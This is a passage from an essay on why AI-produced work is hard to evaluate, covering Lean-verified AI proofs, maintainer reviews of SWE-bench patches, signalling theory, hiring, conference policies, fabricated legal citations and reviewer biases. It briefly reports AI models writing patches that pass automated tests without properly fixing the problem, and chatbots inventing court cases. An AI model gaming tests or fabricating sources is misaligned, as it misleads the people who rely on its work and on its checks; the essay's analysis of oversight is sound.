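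The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced another proof in November 2026. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed the proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. Lean requires the author to write the proof in a formal language, with no gaps for the reader to fill in. Swayne reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that Lean's kernel, which verifies the logical steps, checked both the main theorem and a formal version of the original conjecture. The kernel rejects a mistaken step however well it is written, so the Lean certificate rules out the kind of error that invalidated the 2019 proof.

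Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture Aaronson and Ambainis had in mind. If the definition of influence had been slightly wrong, Lean would have certified a proof of a different theorem. This matters more when a machine also writes the statement, as reportedly happened here. According to *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), AI models generated the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof, while David Turturean of PSI reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness. The physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version, according to *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу*, on the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

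Reading a formal statement requires knowledge of the field, but it takes far less work than reading the proof. When Anthropic models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis later that month, they produced 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody is going to read all of that, but a number theorist can read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on, and leave the rest to the checker.

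Four researchers who had solved a special case in August worked through the Aaronson-Ambainis proof and wrote their own version, adding an explanation of why the theorem is true. They used Anthropic's public models in this work. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the argument around four main steps and connects each one to earlier mathematics. It accepts weaker numerical bounds than the original to make the ideas clearer. Other mathematicians can now try a step from the proof on a different problem, which is hard to do with a certificate alone.

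A month earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. This proof came with no such explanation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that it had a Lean certificate but that no human seemed to have understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career, told him that the proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Mathematicians could already rely on the theorem but could not yet learn much from it.

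In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, and believed it because of the Lean certificate and the experts who had gone through it. He adds that he is no longer an expert on the conjecture. He was still the right person to explain what the result meant. When the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and has no effect on the quantum algorithm for factoring. Domingos had accepted the proof but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, an error that no proof checker can prevent.

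### Code that passes its tests

Software tests look a little like Lean certificates but are much weaker. A test runs the program on particular inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A date function can pass a test for 29 February 2024 and still fail on 1 March 2100.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that people reported in real open-source projects. An AI model receives the problem description and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the grader then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, as well as tests that passed before and should still pass. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the project.

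METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

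The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

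Many of the rejections were for untidy code that ignored the project's conventions, which causes problems for the next person who has to change it. Other patches broke something elsewhere or did not properly fix the problem, although they had passed tests written to detect those failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, passed far more of the tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem.

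The comparison put the models at some disadvantage because each had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR says its results do not show a limit on what the models can do, and it expects better prompting to remove many of the faults. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the size of the gap in late 2026 may be quite different.

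Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI says the tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. METR looked for this problem and found only one case among 27 problems. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems have some flaw. Somebody has to judge whether a set of tests is any good, because more tests can't settle that question.

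When maintainers reviewed patches that their own projects had once accepted, they approved only 68% of them. Standards may have risen since, and the reviewers lacked some of their usual tools. But experienced people also disagree about what is good enough, so a maintainer's decision is an uncertain measure of quality.

### When the answer key is an expert's opinion

A version of this problem arose in medicine before the current generation of AI. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), by Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, describes how managers at a large US hospital evaluated five machine-learning tools for medical diagnosis. Every tool came with high accuracy scores, which its developers had calculated by comparing its output with labels that qualified experts had attached to each case. Engineers call these labels the ground truth. When the hospital tried the tools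 in practice, none met expectations.

The managers looked for the reason and found that the labels were much less certain than the name suggests. A label records what an expert concluded, but not how she reached that conclusion or how sure she was, and the tools had been trained only on the conclusions. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow can look at last year's scan or phone the doctor who ordered the new one. Lebovitz and her colleagues argue that doctors rely on this kind of practical know-how to cope with uncertainty.

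Those tools are many generations behind current AI, so the study does not show how well a model reads a scan in 2026, but the point about scoring still holds. A tool with 95% accuracy on such a test agrees with the labels 95% of the time. If the experts who wrote the labels would have disagreed with one another about a tenth of the cases, a manager cannot tell from the score whether the tool is better or worse than they are. This problem does not arise with RSA-896, because the correct product is the same no matter who is asked.

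### Whether evaluation is generally easier

In *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, argued that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of tasks. He wanted people to supervise AI systems doing research, partly with the help of other AI systems, so they would need to judge results they could not easily have produced. His first example was P versus NP, but most of the others came from ordinary life. Spectators can follow a football match they could never play in. People can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Employers can judge their staff in much less time than the staff spend working; otherwise, promotions would be close to random.

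Leike's hardest case was academic research, which he admitted is difficult to evaluate. Writing a paper usually takes months and reviewing it takes hours, yet he thought the reviews contain useful information. He cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees considered the same papers and reached the same decision on 77% of them. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The committees could also have agreed on a paper because both had missed the same error.

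John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, thinks people overlook most failures of evaluation, because a fault nobody notices does not feel like a failure. His best-known example comes from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds I Learned From Air Conditioner Ratings On Amazon* (2022). A portable air conditioner with a single hose takes air from the room, heats it and blows it out of the window. Hot outside air then leaks in to replace it, which undoes part of the cooling. A second hose solves the problem, but many of the top-rated models had only one, and buyers who felt cold air coming out of the front gave them five stars.

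Wentworth extended the argument to expert work in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an engineer for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client's ignorance limits what she can get from the engineer, however skilled he is, because she asks for the wrong thing and could not recognise the right one.

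Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the air conditioner example and argued that the second hose makes less difference than Wentworth suggested. Leike's claim that evaluating is easier than generating is also compatible with evaluation being hard. Wentworth does not design air conditioners, yet he used basic physics to work out what was wrong with this one. That took him much less effort than designing a better machine would have, so his example partly supports Leike. The other buyers either didn't know the physics or had no reason to think about it.

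Leike gave an example much like Wentworth's. Without laboratory equipment, buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label promises, and he noted that low-quality products often flood such markets. Both men therefore accept that buyers reward quality they can see and miss much of the rest. They disagree about how much valuable work resembles a smartphone and how much resembles a supplement. A contract resembles both in part, because the client can see whether it names the right parties and price but cannot tell what an indemnity clause will do in a bankruptcy.

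Leike's comparison may also be the wrong one for someone using AI. Suppose a paper takes 400 hours to write and 20 hours to review. Reviewing is then twenty times faster than writing, and a field in which everybody does some of both can keep up. If an AI system produces the paper in an hour, reviewing it is still twenty times faster than writing it by hand, but takes twenty times as long as producing it with AI. A reader who receives ten such papers in a week has 200 hours of reviewing to do, so she will have to skip most of it or find a quicker way to decide which papers deserve her time.

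## Why polished work is no longer good evidence of sound work

Readers with too much to read have always sorted it quickly by how well each piece is written. An editor who finds correctly formatted statistics, earlier literature cited where it belongs and clear sentences will expect the research to be competent too, and used to be right more often than not. This habit rests on the second premise of the argument, that people learned to produce work and to assess it through the same practice. The habit works as long as people who cannot do the research can seldom write it up convincingly, even if good writing does not improve the research.

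### What a good letter used to cost

In *AI and hiring*, Hempton (2026) writes that his investment firm, Bronte, used to interview everyone who had a reasonable claim to a job and sent a CV personalised in any way to the firm. Most interviews lasted five minutes. The firm wanted intelligence and curiosity, which Hempton says are hard to find by reading CVs. A personalised CV doesn't prove that an applicant has either, but to write one she had to find out what Bronte did, which somebody sending out two hundred applications would not have done.

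Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as his example. Suppose one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second only ½, because the second group finds studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for the more able workers, who spend 0.75, but not for the less able, who would have to spend 1.5. The employer can therefore tell the groups apart by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

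The signal works only because it costs the two groups different amounts. If a machine supplied the 1.5 units to anybody for 0.1, everyone would buy them and the employer would again be unable to tell the groups apart. Professional documents used to take experts far less time to produce than they took anyone else. A patent lawyer could write a claim in the right form in an hour or so, while an inventor would first have had to learn how.

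Signals of this kind matter most for what economists call *credence goods*, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples was an appendix operation, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Similarly, someone who trusts a legal opinion because it is well written may never find out whether it was sound.

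### Easy to read and easy to believe

Readers may also trust smooth text without reasoning about its author. Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easy a reader finds something to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, and the easy ones somewhat more often.

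Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the reader is used to. Jochim Hansen, Alice Dechêne and Michaela Wänke reported in *Discrepant Fluency Increases Subjective Truth* (2008) that statements that were easy to process gained credibility when they followed harder ones. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Christian Unkelbach trained people on statements where the easier ones tended to be false, and afterwards they were more inclined to believe the harder ones. He concluded that people trust ease of reading because experience has taught them that it usually goes with truth. If he is right, they can learn to stop trusting it, provided that somebody tells them when they have been wrong.

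In a related and well-known experiment from 2007, 40 students solved tricky arithmetic problems more accurately when the problems were in a faint, hard-to-read font, supposedly because the effort made them think harder. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), and found no effect. So there is little reason to expect people to review AI-written reports more carefully if they are printed in a hard-to-read font. All these experiments used single sentences or short puzzles. A lawyer reading a forty-page agreement has much more to go on, and the effect of smooth prose on her may be larger or smaller.

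### How much a reader can infer from polish

Even a reader who is immune to such effects has good reason to pay attention to polish if sound work is polished more often than unsound work. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much polish should raise the reader's confidence. Suppose a manager receives 200 reports, of which 100 are sound. Before AI, 90 of the sound reports and 30 of the unsound ones are polished. Since 90 of the 120 polished reports are sound, learning that a report is polished raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to 75%.

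Now suppose AI systems help with the writing, so that 95 of the sound reports and 90 of the unsound ones are polished. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such case.

| | Sound and polished | Unsound and polished | Chance that a polished report is sound | Chance that an unpolished report is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90 | 30 | 75% | 12.5% |
| With AI | 95 | 90 | 51% | 33% |

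Polish now raises the chance that a report is sound by only about one percentage point, because a sound report is only 1.06 times as likely to be polished as an unsound one. It used to be three times as likely. Clumsiness is still evidence that a report is unsound, though weaker than before, and only 15 of the 200 reports are clumsy.

If the manager keeps approving every polished report, the number of unsound reports she approves rises from 30 to 90. She would see no sign of the change in the reports themselves, because she would just be getting more polished reports, and those had usually been sound.

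The reports have not become worse, since half are sound in both rows. Suppose AI also improved the substance, so that 80% of reports were sound. A polished report would then be sound 81% of the time, and the manager could trust her reports more than she ever had. But she could not infer this improvement from the polish, so she would need other evidence of it.

### Proposals on Freelancer.com

Employers on Freelancer.com, a website where people hire programmers and others for short jobs, have lost a signal in a similar way. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, along with the 2.7 million applications for them. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250, and each application consisted of a price and a short proposal, like a cover letter. They used a language model to score the proposals from 0 to 18, giving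 most weight to whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the task. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. Employers had good reason to give proposals less weight, because the score had stopped predicting how the job would be rated. In the earlier period, each extra point in the score went with a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in the chance that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, there was no such relationship.

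Click records show that before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half between opening a job description and applying. Those who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and did better work if they got the job. In April 2023 the site introduced a button that writes the proposal. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the button, those that took longer scored slightly lower. The time an applicant spent still predicted good work in 2024, but employers cannot see it.

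Before ChatGPT, employers paid a premium for tailored applications, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear premium for general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. An applicant could paste the same well-written paragraph into a hundred applications, so it showed little about her interest in any particular job. Tailoring had been evidence that an applicant had paid attention to the employer's problem, and employers lost that evidence after ChatGPT.

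Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by modelling the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulating it without the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes in actual hiring, and real proposals kept part of their value as a signal. The simulated employers came out less than 1% ahead, because they also paid lower wages. Workers' gains from the market fell by 4%.

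The employers began to discount proposals within months of ChatGPT's release, probably because the quality of a small coding job is fairly easy to judge once it's done. The employer can see whether the website works, and leaves a rating. A client who files a contract in a drawer gets no such feedback, so she could go on trusting good prose for years after it stopped being a guide to the quality of the work. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, notes that nobody has yet tested how quickly readers adjust.

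### Scientific manuscripts

Scientific papers are harder to judge than websites, and reviewers have relied on the writing for longer. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They identified probable AI assistance from the wording of the abstracts, using a detector trained to distinguish human abstracts from versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. For preprints posted since the start of 2023, they used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality.

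More complex writing went with a higher chance of acceptance by a journal or conference among papers without detectable AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, where they used reviewers' scores as the measure of quality. They conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research.

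That conclusion may be too strong. Fourie points out that making fluent prose easier to produce should, on its own, weaken the link between prose and quality until it disappears. For the link to turn negative, there must be another cause, such as authors with weaker research using AI more. He also thinks the way the study sorted papers could produce the reversal by itself, because the detector's errors vary with the same text features the study measured. For example, the detector might mainly catch authors who paste in ornate AI prose without editing it. Those authors may also be careless about their experiments, in which case the ornate prose would identify careless people without showing anything about AI-assisted papers in general. The ICLR check uses a better measure of quality but does not solve this problem.

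Complexity is also an imperfect measure of polish. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that readers judged authors who used needlessly long words to be less intelligent. The manuscripts also date from before mid-2024, and AI prose was easier to recognise then. It is safer to conclude from the study that complex prose is no longer a good sign in papers with detectable AI assistance than that it has become a bad one.

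### Writers working in a second language

Even before AI, polish was poor evidence of the quality of some writers' work. Readers who relied on the prose used to underrate a Brazilian chemist with excellent data and halting English. Fourie cites a survey across eight countries by Tatsuya Amano and colleagues, which asked researchers about rejections they attributed to their English. Among those with one English-language publication, researchers from countries with moderate or low proficiency in English were about two and a half times as likely as native speakers to report such a rejection.

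AI assistance can make such people's writing a better guide to their ability, according to experiments on hiring and start-up investment reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026). According to Columbia Business School, more than 1,100 people each wrote four submissions, two in their own field and two outside it, and used ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, assessed the submissions. The experimenters knew each writer's real background, so they could measure how accurate the evaluators' guesses were.

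Overall, the writers' access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. The evaluators seem to have noticed, since their demand for more expensive information, such as background checks, rose by about 6% to 9%. But access to ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate when they assessed writers from countries where English is not the main language.

Cowgill and colleagues explain both results with one model, in which the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, her expertise, the boost she gets from AI, and luck. The important quantity is the covariance between expertise and boost, which measures whether experts or non-experts gain more. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 7 without AI and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's pitch and 3 to the novice's, they score 8 and 7, and the evaluator can barely tell them apart. Suppose another expert and novice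 both write poor English, and their pitches would score 4 and 3 without AI. AI can put the expert's knowledge into good sentences, but the novice has less knowledge to express. If AI adds 4 points to the expert's pitch and 1 to the novice's, they score 8 and 4, and the evaluator can tell them apart much more easily than before.

In the model, AI can also improve evaluators' accuracy if it helps novices so much more than experts that novices' work looks better, because evaluators who know this can treat better-looking work as a sign of a novice. Editors could use ornate AI prose this way if it were a reliable sign of weak research. Readers are worst off when experts' and novices' work looks alike. Across the experiments as a whole, novices gained slightly more than experts, though the estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

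Scientists working in a second language also seem to publish more with AI. In the preprint data, output after adopting AI rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. These figures are rough. Fourie notes that other detectors often mistake unassisted second-language prose for AI writing, and that a researcher who posts more papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged, which makes the flag look like the start of a productive period. But requiring everyone to write unaided would restore the old signal, which was always unfair to people writing in a second language.

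### What institutions ask for instead

When readers can no longer judge work by its prose, they turn to other evidence. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would undo some of the gain for outsiders. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a theoretical paper from September 2026 by four researchers at Stanford and Cornell that reaches a similar conclusion about hiring. In their model, employers who learn less from applications give more weight to work experience. This most hurts people who suit the job but have no experience, because the application was their only chance to show that they suit it. The model also suggests adding a cheap intermediate test, which would give the employer some new evidence about the applicant before deciding whether to pay for a full evaluation.

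The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or many more if it did nothing. It limited each author to five submissions, but STOC's public list still reached 1,665.

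More unusually, every paper needs a video in which an author appears on screen and explains the work for 20 to 30 minutes, including the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors had to overcome. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Even a paper whose proof has a Lean certificate can be rejected this way, because the conference also wants speakers who can answer questions about their results.

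A video is a costly signal in Spence's sense. Someone who understands a proof can explain it in an evening, while someone who doesn't must first learn it or risk embarrassment. But an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a lemma is necessary. The video also brings back part of the old language problem, since a nervous speaker with weak English may give a poor talk about a proof she understands well. According to STOC's instructions, production quality will not count, but there is no similar assurance about spoken English.

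Other new rules make reputation more visible. Submissions to STOC are no longer anonymous, partly because the committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and STOC's *Call for Papers* requires them to disclose any substantial use of AI. Disclosure is a weak signal, because authors can simply leave it out and readers can rarely check. STOC puts submissions to ICLR at 60,000 for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. ICLR now allows 20 papers per author, but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. ICLR is treating a track record as evidence of quality, much as the employers in the Stanford and Cornell model do, and a talented newcomer with two good papers can submit only one.

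Hiring committees have the same difficulty with a candidate's list of publications, which was once good evidence of ability because papers took so long to write. In parts of Europe, committees already commonly read only a few works chosen by the candidate. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, writes that every hiring committee she has served on asked applicants for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did so. Research funders in Germany and the Netherlands also look at only a few publications. This removes the reward for producing many papers, but the committee still has to question the candidate to find out whether she understands the ones she sent.

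All this takes time. Watching each of STOC's videos once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of its committee, though reading the papers closely would take far longer. An October 2026 set of recommendations to mathematics departments, carried by the blog aggregator Planet Musings, concedes that new ways of evaluating research may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. Universities can ask their staff to take on that work, but a client with an AI-drafted contract has no author to interview. If she asks the AI system to explain the contract, the explanation will be as fluent as the draft, whether or not the contract is sound.

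## Why subtle flaws get past reviewers

A client who ignores the prose and reads the contract for its substance may still miss what is wrong with it, and so may her lawyer. The fourth premise of the argument is that the errors left in AI work are hard for an untrained person to see. Most of the relevant experiments tested trained people, who should find the errors more easily, and they also missed many. Some errors get through only because nobody checks the work for them.

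### Errors that one search would have found

In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. The figure comes from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. In December 2025 the database contained 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill.

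Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but professionals make the same mistake. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the newspaper as understanding that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

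Looking up a citation takes a minute or two and needs no professional judgement, but nobody had checked these citations before filing. Reading the brief more carefully would not have helped much, because an invented case can have parties, a court and a year just like a real one. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem persists despite courts' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper which found that service workers neglected to validate AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

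The database does not measure how often people file invented citations. Charlotin explains that it covers decisions in cases where AI produced false content, not every fake citation or every use of AI in court. A fake citation that neither the judge nor the other side looked up will not appear in it. The rise since 2025 may also be partly due to judges becoming more suspicious.

Invented citations are also the easiest part of a bad brief to repair. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the text with AI without checking the citations, then filed a new version that no longer presented the invented passages as quotations but still described the cases wrongly. A clerk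 could have confirmed that the false quotations were gone, but finding the remaining errors required reading and understanding the decisions. Hicks also mentions AI-written arguments that "quietly hurt the client", a harm that looking up the citations would not reveal, since they could all be accurate.

### Flaws that seldom appear

As drafts improve, even a careful reviewer finds flaws less often, and people tend to miss what they seldom find. Psychologists call this tendency the *prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the miss rate rose four-fold when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

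Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The service's expert radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12%. The images were the same both times, so the gap cannot be explained by how difficult they were to read.

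The tendency to miss rare targets is partly sensible. If very few women in a screening programme have cancer, a faint shadow is probably harmless, and recalling everyone who has one would frighten hundreds of healthy women. But attention also fades. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. Researchers have found the effect hard to eliminate, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

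All these experiments used images, and the searchers knew what they were looking for. A lawyer reading a contract often doesn't know what flaw to look for, which may make her task harder. But reading a contract may hold a person's attention better than searching a long series of X-rays.

The harm done by the prevalence effect depends on how many flaws there are to miss. Suppose a firm reviews 1,000 documents a year, 20% of them have a serious flaw, and its reviewers catch 80% of the flawed ones. AI then improves the drafts so that only 2% have one, but the reviewers, who now rarely find anything, catch only half. These figures are invented. The last row shows what happens if the firm also produces ten times as many documents.

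| | Documents | Flawed | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Better drafts | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Better drafts, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

At the same volume, the firm's clients are better off with AI, because missed flaws fall from 40 to 10. Even if the firm dismissed all its reviewers, only 20 flaws would get through, so inattentive reviewing alone would not leave clients worse off than before. But firms tend to produce more drafts when drafting is easier. The number of missed flaws passes the old figure of 40 once the volume has more than quadrupled, and reaches 100 at ten times the volume. That total matters to an insurer who pays for every failure, even though a client with a single contract is still only a quarter as likely to receive a flawed one.

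Reviewers also encounter fewer flaws. A reviewer who reads 100 documents a month used to find 16 flaws in them. Now she finds one and misses another. If AI removes the obvious errors first, the ones that remain are the hardest to see, and her catch rate would fall even if she stayed fully attentive.

### What a finished draft leaves out

People who start from a given number tend to stay near it, even when they know it means nothing. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence in a shoplifting case. Those who rolled a 9 chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 chose about five. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a similar study in which researchers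 gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

An AI draft is a far better starting point than a random one, because most of it is usually right, but a reader who starts from it may think only about what is in it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this effect in *Fault Trees* (1978). They gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. People with the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". For another group, whose diagram left out several of the main causes, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics also underestimated how much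 was missing.

A client could read a contract sentence by sentence, agree with every one, and still miss that it has no provision for late payment. To notice the gap, she needs her own idea of what such a contract should contain.

Axios describes a Yale School of Medicine study, reported in May 2026, in which clinical notes written by AI often omitted important details, such as how long the patient had had symptoms. First-year medical students who used the AI drafts to revise their notes still kept up the quality of those notes, perhaps because they had written their own versions first. A doctor who starts from the AI note has only her memory of the patient to compare it with.

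For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of this behaviour in 9,830 conversations that users had with Claude during one week in January. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations gave fuller instructions, and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than users in other conversations. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

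A finished-looking product may discourage questions, but Anthropic also offers other explanations. People may have run the code or shown the document to a colleague outside the conversation. Accuracy may also matter less for some tasks, such as designing a web page. The differences are small, and Anthropic did not assign users to either kind of conversation, so the finished look may not have caused them.

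### Wrong advice from a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or overlook what the machine missed, when checking for oneself would have given a better result. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research from aviation, medicine and the armed forces and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

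In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial tested whether doctors with training in AI are still prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. For each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

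Physicians with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, even though half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound and nobody had to read any of them. But no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from missing out on good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study that did make this comparison and found that wrong AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were with no recommendations.

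Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had each doctor answer twice to separate the good effects of an AI's answers from the bad. Forty-six physicians in dermatology first answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

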